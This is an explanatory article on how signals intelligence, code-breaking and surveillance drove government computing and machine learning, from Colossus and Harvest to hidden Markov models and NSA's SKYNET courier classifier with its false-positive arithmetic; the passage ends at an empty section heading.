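# Code-breaking, signals intelligence and surveillance as drivers of AI development in government

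## What the agencies do and why they want machine learning

Signals intelligence is intelligence that a state gets by intercepting communications, such as phone calls, emails and radio messages, and other electronic signals. The US National Security Agency's (NSA) *Signals Intelligence (SIGINT) Overview* also lists radars and weapons systems as sources. The NSA is the best-known state organization whose main work is signals intelligence. Others include Britain's GCHQ and Israel's Unit 8200.

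The agencies collect far more than their staff can read, and some of it is in cipher, which makes reading it a mathematical problem. Computers help with both problems, which is why the agencies wanted them long before they wanted machine learning (GCHQ traces its present supercomputers to Colossus, a wartime code-breaking machine). It is harder to settle how much of modern AI exists because of that demand, since an agency may have funded a method from the start or bought what companies had already developed for other customers. A government that can hide a code-breaking success for decades might now be able to hide an advanced AI laboratory too, both from its own public and from foreign inspectors.

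In machine learning, software finds patterns in examples, so programmers do not have to write out the rules. *Pioneering a New National Security*, GCHQ's 2021 paper on its plans for AI, describes the process. The software tests a huge number of candidate procedures against training data and uses the results to find better ones. It finally selects one, which computer scientists call a model.

### Breaking, sorting, watching

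The agencies' oldest job is cryptanalysis, which means finding ways to read or forge protected messages without being given the key. A cipher scrambles a message under the control of a key, which is in effect a large secret number, and the code-breaker looks for statistical patterns that remain after the scrambling. In a simple cipher that swaps each letter for another, the most common symbol in a long English message probably stands for E, and the code-breaker can soon work out the rest. Machine learning looks well suited to this search because it can pick up patterns that nobody specified in advance, and anyone who knows the cipher can generate as many training examples as they like. But designers of modern ciphers aim for output that nobody can tell from random data, so there may be no pattern to find.

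An agency starts sorting material once it can read it, or at least hear it. Much of the material may come from bulk collection, which means intercepting large volumes of communications without first choosing individual targets. Some of it is content, meaning the words themselves, and some is metadata, which records who contacted whom, when, from where and for how long. NSA says its material is frequently in foreign languages and dialects, so software that transcribes speech, identifies languages and translates them is useful. Other software then ranks the results and flags a few for a person to look at. *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*, a report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, lists translation and speaker identification as one group of uses for AI in intelligence work, and the filtering of bulk collection as another.

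Surveillance means watching a person or a place continuously, often for weeks, through cameras, phone locations or online activity. Intelligence agencies do this, and so do police forces with similar tools. A camera that never switches off records 8,760 hours a year, which would take nearly six people to watch at 1,500 hours each. Machine learning recognises faces and objects, links sightings of the same person, and flags departures from a usual pattern. RUSI's researchers called the analysis of individuals "behavioural analytics". They thought its more ambitious forms, which try to predict what one person will do, were likely to be of limited value for assessing threats.

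They also found no use of AI that could replace human judgement. According to a UK government news story about a later report, AI tools can identify patterns and anomalies "beyond human capability". GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation had commissioned that report from a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. Both claims can be true despite the slight tension between them, because software can compare ten million phone records in a way no person could and still be unable to determine whether an unusual one belongs to someone who poses a threat.

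These jobs overlap with ordinary commerce to very different degrees, which matters for judging who drove what. Phone companies, search engines and broadcasters all want transcription, translation and ranking, so an agency that needs them is one customer among many. Shops and city councils also buy cameras. But hardly anyone outside government has a budget for reading other people's encrypted messages. If intelligence work pushed computing somewhere the market would not have taken it, it most likely did so through code-breaking. An agency is most likely to buy other people's inventions for sorting.

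### The reading gap

David Imbordino, the head of NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said at a conference in September 2026 that "volume has always been a problem," according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*.

If an agency intercepts one million three-minute phone calls, it has 50,000 hours of audio. An analyst who listens for 1,500 hours a year would need about 33 years to hear it all once. At an assumed $100,000 a year per analyst, the listening would cost about $3.3 million, and most of the calls would be too old to be useful by the time the analyst heard them.

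At commercial rates, machine transcription of the same million calls would cost $18,000 with OpenAI's *Whisper*, a general-purpose speech recognition model priced at $0.006 a minute. Transcribing the calls as people speak would cost $51,000 with OpenAI's *GPT-Live-Transcribe*, priced at $0.017 a minute. Live translation would cost $102,000 at the $0.034 a minute listed in OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

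These prices are for outside customers, and it would be unwise for an agency to send secret intercepts to a company's public service. It would run the software on a classified network, a government network cut off from the public internet and cleared for secret data. This is feasible because OpenAI has released versions of Whisper for anyone to download, and the agency would then pay for hardware, electricity and staff. Accuracy is a bigger worry than price. Intercepted speech may be faint, in a dialect with few recordings to learn from, or deliberately obscure. Even a perfect transcript doesn't reveal what a speaker means by a code word such as "wedding".

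Transcribing the million calls would also shorten the backlog only from 33 years to 20. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so the calls would yield 450 million words. An analyst who reads 250 words a minute would need 30,000 hours, or 20 years, to read them. Analysts could also search the transcripts, which helps a great deal when they know which name or number to look for, but rather little when they are trying to find out whether any of the calls matter.

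Ranking makes the larger difference, but it also produces false positives. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that a system wrongly flags. If 100 of the million calls matter, and a system finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it produces about 10,000 false flags alongside the 90 correct ones. An analyst can listen to all the flagged calls in about 500 hours, or four months, so the system greatly reduces the workload. But fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, and probably nobody will ever hear the ten calls the system missed.

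Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens between the flag and any action. GCHQ's stated policy is for AI to collect and highlight data for analysts to review, supporting their decisions rather than making them. NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, made a similar promise in August 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* quotes him as saying that use of the technology "will always require that human to double-, triple-check". There is reason to ask whether anyone keeps that promise, because checking 10,000 flags properly takes four months, whereas clicking "approve" 10,000 times takes a day or two.

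### Why nobody tries every key

Trying keys until one fits is hopeless against a modern cipher, even with a bigger computer, although popular accounts of code-breaking suggest this method.

A common key length is 128 bits (binary digits, each either 0 or 1), which allows 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tested 10^18 keys (a billion billion) every second would need 3.4 × 10^20 seconds to try them all. That is nearly 11 trillion years, or about 780 times the age of the universe. The assumed speed is generous, because the largest supercomputers perform around 10^18 arithmetic operations per second and testing one key takes many operations. On average, the right key would turn up halfway through the search. A million such machines working together would still need about 11 million years to try every key.

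The same machine would try every key of a 56-bit cipher, the key length in the US government's standard of the 1970s, in less than a tenth of a second. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 72 extra bits in a 128-bit key lengthen the search to trillions of years. To finish the 128-bit search in one year, a code-breaker would have to find a way to remove about 43 bits' worth of work.

A learning system also cannot find the key by gradually improving its guesses, because it needs some sign that one guess is better than another. A good cipher gives no such sign, because a key with one wrong bit produces output as garbled as a key with sixty wrong bits.

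So code-breakers make progress by avoiding the search, and one way to do that is to find a mathematical shortcut. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers set up a secure connection, depends on problems such as splitting a very large number into its prime factors. Experts generally believe that this is hard for ordinary computers, but nobody has proved it, and a better method would greatly reduce the work. A large enough quantum computer could use such a method, so governments are moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses public-key methods meant to resist attack by both future quantum computers and ordinary ones.

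An agency can also exploit a faulty implementation of a sound cipher. If a programmer's mistake limits the key generator to 2^40 different keys, each key still looks like 128 random bits, but the imaginary machine above can try them all in about a millionth of a second. Sometimes the agency steals the key, or breaks into the phone and reads the message before it is encrypted.

The cipher itself is the best-defended part of the system. Software that finds programming errors or helps mathematicians discover new shortcuts could therefore be more useful to an agency than pattern recognition on encrypted text. AI systems have begun to help with both finding errors and mathematical research.

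### Exploit or repair

A signals intelligence agency has reason to hide which systems it has broken, because targets who find out will change them, and years of work may then lose most of their value. It also has reason to hide which systems it cannot break, since targets who learn this will move to them.

The same agencies must also protect their own countries' systems. NSA describes its field, cryptology, as including both signals intelligence and cybersecurity. These two jobs can conflict because countries mostly buy the same phones, routers and operating systems, so a flaw that gets NSA into a foreign ministry may also get a foreign service into an American hospital. The agency can keep the flaw secret and use it, or tell the manufacturer and lose the use of it. Repairing only the hospital's copy would carry some risk of revealing the flaw.

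Jason Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, describe how this happened with "zero-day" vulnerabilities, software flaws that the makers do not yet know about. The US government was an early and heavy user of them, but NSA's own hackers thought some were so dangerous that they wanted to tell the vendor. The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), the written policy for such decisions, makes disclosure the default unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. How much the policy restrains agencies depends on what the officials who apply it count as overriding, and outsiders rarely see those judgments.

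The decision to keep a flaw secret also depends heavily on the chance that somebody else will find it. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of doing so each year. An agency that keeps the flaw secret for three years then runs a risk of about 14%. If AI tools raise the yearly chance to 50%, the three-year risk is nearly 88%, and secrecy is much harder to justify. These figures are invented, and the real rates are disputed. Healey and Daniel expect AI to uncover a very large number of new flaws and argue that the process has to change to handle them.

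Ciphers present the same conflict with higher stakes. In December 2026, NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint statement after American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. (The statement uses "super intelligence", or SI, the administration's official term for AI, which does not imply that a system surpasses humans.) They judged that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" but still called for faster upgrades. NSA, the country's main code-breaking agency, was therefore publicly urging everyone to replace cryptography that it might one day have liked to break.

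In a separate warning, quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten*, NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". The two phrases conflict less than they seem to, because encrypted data can stay useful for years. NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting material they cannot read, in the hope of decrypting it later, and CBS News says intelligence agencies in the United States and elsewhere do this. If someone breaks an encryption method in 2035, they could read messages sent with it in 2026, because repairs protect only messages sent afterwards.

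Secrecy also helps those repairing a security flaw, because publishing it before the fix is in place helps anyone who wants to exploit it. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, confirmed that he had received a briefing. "No, we can't give you all the details yet," he wrote in a post quoted in Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Outsiders can't tell whether an agency that says nothing about a flaw is exploiting it or helping to fix it.

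### Where the evidence comes from

What outsiders know about the agencies' machine learning comes from material the agencies chose to release, material disclosed against their wishes, and inference from things too large or too public to hide, such as buildings and contracts. Very little of this evidence was meant to give a complete picture. Agreement between different kinds of evidence counts for more than repetition within one kind, because two officials' speeches probably mislead in the same direction, while a leaked budget and a published contract are likely to mislead in different ones.

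| Kind of evidence | What it is good for | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|
| Declassified history | What an agency built, and for which problem | The agency picks what to release, often decades later; successes make better reading than failures |
| Leaked documents | Internal plans and capabilities at one date | The leaker's access and choices decide what outsiders see; internal slides often advertise a project to its funders |
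| Studies of grants and contracts | Who paid whom, and for what | Secret spending is missing; a payment does not prove that the work depended on it |
| Published experiments | What a method achieves under stated conditions | Researchers favour positive results and often test weakened ciphers; agencies may hold back their best work |
| Press reports and official statements | Current purchases, policies and disputes | Officials have budgets and reputations to defend; unnamed sources have motives that readers cannot check |
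| Investigations | How a system affects the people subject to it | Witnesses with a grievance come forward more readily; routine use attracts less attention than abuse |
| Resource estimates | How much money, power and hardware a secret project would need | The answer follows from the assumptions, and small changes in them can move it a long way |
| Legal texts and audits | What the rules permit and what inspectors found | Written rules may differ from practice; inspectors depend on the access they get |

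## What declassified history shows about code-breaking and computing

Much of what NSA has released about its early decades concerns machines. Samuel Snyder, a code-breaker and computer specialist at NSA and its predecessors from 1936 to 1964, wrote a good deal of this material. Snyder (1964), in *History of NSA General-Purpose Electronic Digital Computers*, described each computer for readers inside the government. Snyder (1977), in *Influence of U.S. Cryptologic Organizations on the Digital Computer Industry*, sought to win the agencies credit that published histories of computing had denied them. That aim is a reason for caution when he calls something a "first".

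### Colossus and its American descendants

By 1940 German military headquarters were encrypting important teleprinter messages with a cipher machine made by the Lorenz company. Staff at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre, found a way to read the messages, but it required far too much counting to do by hand. Tommy Flowers, a telephone engineer at the British Post Office, built Colossus to do the counting electronically. Colossus read an intercepted message from a loop of paper tape at 5,000 characters a second, compared it with patterns that the Lorenz machine's wheels could have produced, and counted how often a slight statistical bias showed up. The wheel position with the highest count was probably the right one.

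Boone and Hearn (2015), in *Cryptology's Role in the Early Development of Computer Capabilities*, a history that NSA published, date the first success to January 1944, ten months after the push for a faster machine began. For cost they give parts, not money: each Colossus contained between 1,500 and 2,400 vacuum tubes, and Bletchley had ten of the machines by the end of the war. The time needed to process a message fell from weeks to hours. (They also write that Colossus produced plain text, which overstates it a little. It found wheel settings, and people finished the decryption with other equipment.)

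Civilian engineers could not copy Colossus, because the British destroyed eight of the ten machines soon after the war and the other two in the 1960s, and kept the project secret until the 1970s. But people who had seen Colossus work brought that experience to the United States, including Howard Campaigne and James Pendergrass of the US Navy's code-breaking organization. In 1946 the Navy sent Pendergrass to a series of lectures on computers at the University of Pennsylvania, where engineers had built ENIAC to calculate artillery tables for the Army. He and Campaigne then persuaded the Navy to acquire a programmable computer. Other Navy code-breakers had just founded Engineering Research Associates (ERA), which delivered the machine, Atlas, in December 1950 for about $950,000. According to Snyder, ERA's two commercial computers were almost identical to Atlas and its successor.

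Colossus is linked to commercial computers more through staff and money than through design. Snyder wrote that the logic of Atlas followed a computer then under development at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and that its builders drew heavily on a design from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Neither was a code-breaking project. Colin Burke, a university historian whom NSA cleared to read its secret files, similarly found the link between code-breaking and the modern computer more complex than people had thought. Burke argued that wartime emergencies kept American code-breakers from inventing the general-purpose computer themselves, because they always needed a machine for the current cipher.

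### Harvest

In 1955 IBM was developing Stretch, a computer meant to be 100 to 200 times as powerful as the best then in existence, and had run short of money to build one. It offered to sell NSA the first one for $3.5 million. The agency's engineers thought the price was a great bargain but advised against buying it, partly because they did not trust the memory and partly because the design suited problems other than NSA's. According to Snyder's 1964 NSA history, the agency paid for studies of faster memory ($821,203), a more suitable design ($828,340) and better tape drives ($337,443). The contract for programming the machine added another $2.2 million, bringing the total to about $4.2 million, excluding hardware.

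The result was Harvest, a Stretch computer with a large attachment for handling text. An ordinary computer of the time fetched a character, processed it, stored the result, and then went back for the next instruction. Harvest's attachment pulled two streams of characters out of memory at once, compared, combined or counted them according to a pattern the programmer had set up beforehand, and sent back a single stream. This suited code-breaking. To find a repeated stretch of cipher, for example, an analyst runs one message past another at many offsets and counts the matches.

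In 1957, 14 programmers and three engineers evaluating IBM's proposed Harvest computer for NSA estimated that it would run up to 200 times as fast as existing equipment. They worked this out from the design for 15 sample problems, though some later accounts treat it as a measured result. The machine arrived almost five years later, in January 1962, about 15 months late and 32% over the estimated cost. It took 0.3 microseconds to process a character instead of the planned 0.2.

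The one good figure for Harvest's performance in practice comes from a 1960s efficiency report quoted by the website i360Gov. In one run, Harvest took 3 hours and 50 minutes to scan more than seven million messages, each about 500 characters long, for any of 7,000 words and phrases. That is about 500 messages a second. An analyst who skimmed ten messages a minute for 1,500 hours a year would need nearly eight years to get through them. Harvest was a code-breaking machine, but this job was sorting, and people had to supply the list of words because the software could not learn which ones mattered.

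Opinions of Harvest differ with the intended audience. Snyder wrote in 1977 that it "functioned very well throughout" its 14 years. Kent Sieg, an NSA historian, was blunter in an originally classified account, writing that the machine cost more and ran slower than planned and was very difficult to use. Both men could be right, since the computer may have been both exasperating and irreplaceable.

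Harvest's design barely reached civilian computing. IBM never planned a commercial model, and nobody has built another computer with its architecture, according to *Harvest*, a talk by the retired IBM researcher Capek. But automatic tape libraries like Harvest's later became ordinary equipment in large computer centres. Harvest's library held about 44 billion characters, and a mechanical handler fetched and loaded its cartridges without human help. Snyder credited Harvest with influencing IBM's System/360, the company's main commercial line from the mid-1960s, though he did not say which features came from NSA's part of the machine.

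### The Cray-1 and FROSTBURG

When Harvest's mechanical parts wore out in 1976, NSA replaced it with a commercially available computer, the Cray-1, whose designer, Seymour Cray, had started at ERA. Boone and Hearn report that the Cray-1 could perform 100 million floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts) per second. It reached this speed by applying one instruction to a whole list of numbers, which helps when a calculation repeats the same step many times. Code-breaking and weather forecasting both involve many such calculations. The National Center for Atmospheric Research, a civilian laboratory in Colorado, paid $8.86 million for a Cray-1 in 1977.

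Sieg credits NSA with buying the first Cray-1. Boone and Hearn say only that NSA and Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, both took delivery in 1976. Los Alamos received serial number 1 on trial, so Sieg's claim is correct only if a trial does not count as a purchase. Either way, NSA was one of the first two users of a design that later sold widely to civilian customers.

FROSTBURG was NSA's name for a Connection Machine CM-5, made by Thinking Machines Corporation in Massachusetts. NSA used it from 1991 to 1997 for what NSA's Sieg calls questions related to higher mathematics, a phrase that could cover most of cryptanalysis. The machine cost $25 million. After NSA doubled the number of processors from 256 to 512 in 1993, its theoretical maximum speed was 65 billion calculations a second, 650 times the Cray-1's figure. FROSTBURG divided a problem among its processors, which all worked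 at the same time. Developers now train large AI models in this way, on far more processors.

Here the influence ran largely from AI to code-breaking. Danny Hillis conceived the first Connection Machine in the early 1980s as a computer for artificial intelligence, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, supported Thinking Machines' early work. Los Alamos bought a CM-5 twice as large as NSA's. Despite these customers, the company filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

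### Weight of evidence

Two mathematical ideas belong in the history of machine learning more than any of these machines do. The first came from Alan Turing's work at Bletchley Park on the German navy's Enigma cipher. Machine time was scarce, so Turing needed a rule for deciding when a guess was good enough to test by machine, and it had to be one that his clerks could apply with pencil and paper.

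One such guess was that two messages overlapped, meaning that the Enigma machines which produced them had passed through the same sequence of settings. To test it, the clerks lined up the messages at the suspected position and counted the places where both had the same letter. In a true overlap this happens about once in 17 places, because some letters are commoner than others in German and the two machines scramble them identically. In a false one it happens about once in 26, by chance. Each observation therefore favours one explanation by a definite ratio, and Turing turned the ratio into a score:

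weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀ (probability if the guess is right ÷ probability if it is wrong)

Turing measured evidence in decibans, named after Banbury, the town where the clerks' sheets were printed. Ten decibans multiply the odds by 10, and 20 multiply them by 100. A matching letter scores 10 × log₁₀(26/17), or about +1.85, and a mismatch scores 10 × log₁₀((16/17) ÷ (25/26)), or about −0.09.

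If two messages overlap at 100 positions and have the same letter in ten of them, the matches add 18.5 decibans and the 90 mismatches subtract 8.4, for a total of about 10. If the odds were 50 to 1 against the overlap beforehand (−17 decibans), they are now about 5 to 1 against (−7). Another clue worth 12 decibans would bring the total to +5, or roughly 3 to 1 in favour. Logarithms turn a long multiplication into an addition, and a clerk can stop as soon as the total is high or low enough. The sum is right only if the clues are independent. Letters in real language are not quite independent, so Bletchley scored runs of matching letters separately.

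Jack Good, Turing's statistical assistant, published the general method in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950) without explaining its wartime use. A simple spam filter adds up evidence similarly, giving some words positive scores and others negative scores. Spam filters could probably have been developed without the work on Enigma, though. In 1878, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had proposed measuring evidence by the logarithm of the odds, and Abraham Wald independently developed a similar rule for when to stop collecting data while working on wartime military problems in New York.

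A lesser-known part of the same code-breaking work is more clearly linked to later AI. Turing wanted to estimate the chance that the next item he saw would be new to his sample, and found that the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once is a good estimate. If 120 of 1,000 recorded word pairs occur only once, the next pair has about a 12% chance of being new. I. J. Good published this in 1953. In the 1980s Slava Katz at IBM used it in speech recognition, where a system that gives unseen word pairs a probability of zero can never transcribe them.

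### The hidden Markov model

The second idea, now called the hidden Markov model, dates from the 1960s. It is a way to study a sequence of visible symbols by assuming that an invisible process produces them. Leonard Baum developed it with colleagues while working at the Princeton division of the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), where mathematicians did research for NSA.

In a hidden Markov model, the process is in one of several hidden states at each step. It emits a symbol with probabilities that depend on that state, then moves to another state or stays put, with probabilities that also depend only on the current state. IDA's Robert Cave and Lee Neuwirth later gave an example of why this matters to code-breakers. They fitted a model with two hidden states to ordinary English text without giving it any information about the language, and the states corresponded roughly to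 vowels and consonants. The same would happen if somebody first replaced each letter with a different symbol, because the model doesn't use the letters' meanings.

The difficulty is the number of possible hidden paths. With two states and 100 letters there are 2^100 of them, or about 10^30, and the probability of the text is a sum over them all. Baum's group used a shortcut that moves through the text once. Write α_t(j) for the probability of seeing the first t letters and being in state j at the end. Then

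α_t(j) = b_j(x_t) × Σ_i α_{t−1}(i) a_ij

where a_ij is the chance of moving from state i to state j, and b_j(x_t) is the chance that state j emits the t-th letter. All the paths that arrive at the same state share one running total, so 100 letters take a few hundred multiplications.

This gives the probability of a text when the model's numbers are known. To estimate the numbers, the method starts with a guess, calculates how often each move and each letter would have occurred on average given the actual text, and uses those averages as the new guess. Baum and his colleagues proved that the probability of the text never falls from one round to the next. The method may stop at a mediocre answer, but it doesn't need examples labelled with the hidden states, which code-breakers usually don't have.

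IDA's mathematicians published all this work in ordinary journals, with the main papers appearing between 1966 and 1972. James Baker learned of it in a summer job at IDA and applied it to speech in the 1970s, as a student at Carnegie Mellon University. In his system, the hidden states were fragments of sound and the visible symbols were measurements of the audio. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM took up similar methods at about the same time. Hidden Markov models then dominated speech recognition until neural networks replaced them in the 2010s.

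This is the strongest case in the declassified record of code-breaking research contributing to machine learning, because the papers are dated and a known person brought the idea from one field to the other.

Even so, speech researchers might have got there without IDA. The Soviet mathematician Ruslan Stratonovich had published closely related equations by 1960.

### Two secret leads

IDA's openness was a choice, and the agencies often chose secrecy. In two cases, outsiders can use dates to measure how far ahead the secret work was.

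| Discovery | In secret | In public | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key, as a concept | James Ellis, GCHQ, January 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 | Over 6 years |
| A working method based on prime factors | Clifford Cocks, GCHQ, November 1973 | Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, April 1977 | Nearly 3½ years |
| A way for two strangers to agree on a key | Malcolm Williamson, GCHQ, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Nearly 3 years |
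| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974, and NSA | Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |

The first three rows cover the origin of public-key cryptography. Ellis argued that a sender would not need a secret key if the recipient helped scramble the message, but he had no practical method. Cocks, who had recently joined GCHQ, found one in which the recipient multiplies two large primes, announces the product and keeps the primes private. Although GCHQ was first, it made little use of the discovery, partly because the computers of the 1970s were slow at the arithmetic. It did not reveal the work until December 1997, when web browsers were already using versions developed publicly.

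Differential cryptanalysis is a method of attack. The attacker obtains the encryptions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and watches what happens to the difference. Mixing in the key does not hide it, because combining both messages with the same key bits leaves the difference between them unchanged. Only the cipher's lookup tables disturb it, and if they turn one input difference into a particular output difference too often, the attacker can work back towards the key. (Researchers have since trained neural networks to spot such patterns.)

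IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis when it designed the Data Encryption Standard, the 56-bit cipher that the US government adopted in 1977. Neither IBM nor NSA would explain the cipher's substitution tables, so critics suspected that NSA had planted a weakness in them. When Biham and Shamir published the attack in 1990, they found that the tables resisted it unusually well. Their best version against the full cipher needed about 2^47 (140 trillion) chosen messages, which nobody could expect to obtain. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed in 1994 that the team had known of the attack by 1974 and had kept quiet after discussions with NSA, to protect an American advantage over other countries. NSA therefore knew of the attack at least 16 years before it was published, but how much earlier is still unclear.

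NSA therefore helped to keep the cipher strong against an attack that few people knew about. But it had also persuaded IBM that a short key was sufficient, which left the cipher open to anyone who could afford enough hardware to try every key. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published linear cryptanalysis, a different attack that the designers had not foreseen. It needs fewer messages than the earlier attack, and the cipher's tables offer no special protection against it.

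These leads are real but a poor guide to how far ahead an agency might be today. Few academics studied cryptography in the early 1970s, and an idea that fits on a few sheets of paper is easy to hide. Outsiders can measure a lead only after somebody discloses it, so the longest ones may still be secret. Agencies also have little reason to announce discoveries they missed, so the public record may overstate how often they were ahead.

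### Who else was buying

The main evidence that the agencies drove computing is their early purchases. Benson (2024) reproduces an NSA text from about 1954 whose author believed that the agency's five computers were the largest installation in the world, ahead of an outside one with three, and asked readers to help keep this out of the newspapers. By 1968 NSA had more than 100 computers. Burke, quoted in Salon (2013), wrote that its purchases and research contracts "helped establish America as the world's leading computer manufacturer".

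The economist Kenneth Flamm found in *Targeting the Computer* (1987) and *Creating the Computer* (1988) that government support, much of it military, was behind most of the important early American machines, and that commercial demand became more important later. His findings support the claim that the state drove early computing, but they are weaker evidence that code-breakers did. The Army paid for ENIAC to calculate artillery tables, the Census Bureau ordered the first UNIVAC, and the Air Force's air-defence network gave IBM some of its largest contracts of the 1950s.

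Harvest allows an unusually direct comparison because IBM was designing for three kinds of customer at once. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted very fast calculation, NSA wanted to process huge volumes of text, and businesses cared more about price and reliability. According to NSA's 1964 history, IBM settled on a common central processor, with a separate arithmetic unit for the weapons scientists and a streaming attachment for NSA. Intelligence work pushed computing in a direction the market would not have taken, since the streaming attachment, built specially for code-breaking, was the part that no other customer took up.

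In 1956 NSA's director demanded a machine a thousand times faster than those in use, and under Project LIGHTNING the agency budgeted $25 million over five years for research into faster circuits. The contractors produced more than 160 articles and 320 patent applications. In 1964 Snyder wrote that this work was "undoubtedly" the greatest influence on the new generation of very fast computers. By 1977 he had conceded that most commercial machines after LIGHTNING relied mainly on transistors and integrated circuits, which manufacturers could produce more easily in quantity. Missile and space programmes were among the most important early buyers of integrated circuits.

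His other "firsts" need checking too. He called SOLO, a transistor computer that NSA received in 1958, "undoubtedly the first in the world", but Britain's atomic research laboratory at Harwell had a transistor computer running in 1955.

The released histories include failures, but usually mention some benefit that came from them. NSA spent more than $3 million on NOMAD, a machine meant to sort the 37 tons of intercepted material that arrived each month, and cancelled it in 1954. Snyder stressed that the contractor reused the design in a commercial computer. NSA's Sieg admits to "many failures and false starts" without listing most of them, and censors have blacked out parts of his account. Any count of successes and failures based on these documents therefore covers only what NSA agreed to release.

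Boone and Hearn, who had good reason to credit NSA generously, concluded that nobody can say precisely how much each group of customers contributed. The code-breakers' share was probably largest around 1950, when a single order could establish a company, and shrank as the industry grew. Snyder wrote in 1977 that the leading manufacturers could by then pay for most of their research without government help. NSA later built much larger computing centres, but the graphics processors that made modern neural networks practical came from the video game market, which owed very little to NSA.

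## What leaked documents show about machine learning at NSA before 2014

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists a large archive of the agency's internal documents. The histories NSA has released focus on machines it had long since scrapped, whereas Snowden's documents describe software that staff were using or testing at the time, most of it between 2004 and 2013. The documents are evidence for those years only. They predate today's large language models, and NSA may since have replaced every system they describe.

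Journalists published only part of what Snowden copied. Much of the published material consists of slides and staff newsletter articles that promote a tool to colleagues or managers, and the newsletters seldom cover failed projects.

### How SKYNET looked for couriers

Al-Qaeda's leaders used couriers to avoid being overheard, and in 2011 US forces found Osama bin Laden through one. NSA's *SKYNET*, a slide deck dated 5 June 2012, describes an attempt to find more couriers from their phone records. The team had seven known examples, each a phone number paired with a SIM card. It scored about 55 million other pairs, covering every phone seen in Pakistan that had stayed within Pakistan and Afghanistan.

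SKYNET's team looked for unknown people who used their phones the way couriers did. They deliberately avoided the usual method of finding a suspect's associates, which is to trace calls outward from a known phone. In principle, they could therefore find a courier who had never called anyone on NSA's lists.

The software worked from metadata, which the team reduced to 80 measurements, or features, for each phone. One was the number of different cell towers the phone had used, since the known couriers travelled more than most people. Another was the average number of incoming calls per day. NSA's *SKYNET* overview, a second slide deck, lists signs of interest that include phones that only receive calls, frequent swaps of SIM card or handset, frequent switching off, trips on particular days of the week, and companions who travel the same way. All of these have innocent explanations, and a lorry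 driver with two SIM cards and a bad battery would match several.

The team first averaged the features of the known couriers and ranked everyone else by distance from that average, but this worked badly. They then turned to a random forest, a method the statistician Leo Breiman published in 2001.

A random forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone used more than 30 towers last month, that ends by labeling the phone "courier" or "not courier". The software builds the questions itself, choosing those that best separate the examples. It builds each tree from a different random sample of the examples and considers only a few randomly picked features for each question, so the trees make different mistakes. A phone's score is the share of trees that label it "courier". Individual trees are not very reliable, but combining them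 partly cancels out their errors.

To test the forest, the team removed one of the seven couriers, trained on the other six plus 100,000 random Pakistani phones, and checked how high the removed courier scored. They repeated this for each courier, and assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a courier. A lower cut-off score catches more couriers but also flags more innocent people. The team reported the false positive rate at the cut-off that missed half the couriers.

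| Method | False positive rate when half the couriers are missed | Phones NSA was already monitoring among the 500 highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 50% | 0.64 (expected) |
| Distance from average, all features | 20% | not given |
| Distance from average, outgoing calls only | 43% | not given |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 5 |
| Random forest, with extra examples | 0.008% | 21 |

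The extra examples came from NSA's own intelligence reports. The team searched the reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. This added examples but made the training more circular, because the forest was now learning partly from analysts' existing ideas about couriers.

The last column comes from running the finished software on all 55 million phones. The team took the 21 hits as a sign that it was "on the right track", but they are weaker evidence than they seem. If 500 random phones include an average of 0.64 that NSA is monitoring, then it was monitoring about 70,000 of the 55 million, far more than anyone would expect to be couriers. So the hits show that the software gave high scores to the sort of person NSA already watched. Some of the 21 may even have been phones used to train the software, since the slides don't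 indicate that the team excluded those.

### What a flag was worth

A false positive rate of 0.008% is eight innocent people in 100,000, which sounds excellent. But 0.008% of 55 million is 4,400 people.

The number of couriers the software would find depended on how many there were, which nobody outside al-Qaeda knew. If there were 100 and the software missed half, 50 of the 4,450 phones it flagged would belong to couriers, or about 1.1%.

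| Couriers assumed among 55 million phones | Found at a 50% miss rate | Share of flags that are correct, at 0.008% | Share of flags that are correct, at 0.18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 1.1% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 53% | 4.8% |

Turing's decibans show why such a good test gives such a poor result. A flag is 6,250 times as likely for a courier as for anyone else (50% ÷ 0.008%), which is worth 38 decibans, far more than any single clue Bletchley's clerks were adding up. But with 100 couriers, the odds against any one phone being a courier's start at about 550,000 to 1, or −57 decibans, and the flag raises the score only to −19.

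The Wall Street Journal had earlier described a similar calculation by Corey Chivers, a graduate student at McGill University, who compared the search for terrorists to screening for a rare disease. Chivers assumed that one monitored person in a million was a terrorist, and the newspaper noted that the result depends on that assumption. For half of SKYNET's flags to be correct, about 8,800 of the 55 million would have to be couriers.

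### The critics and the reply

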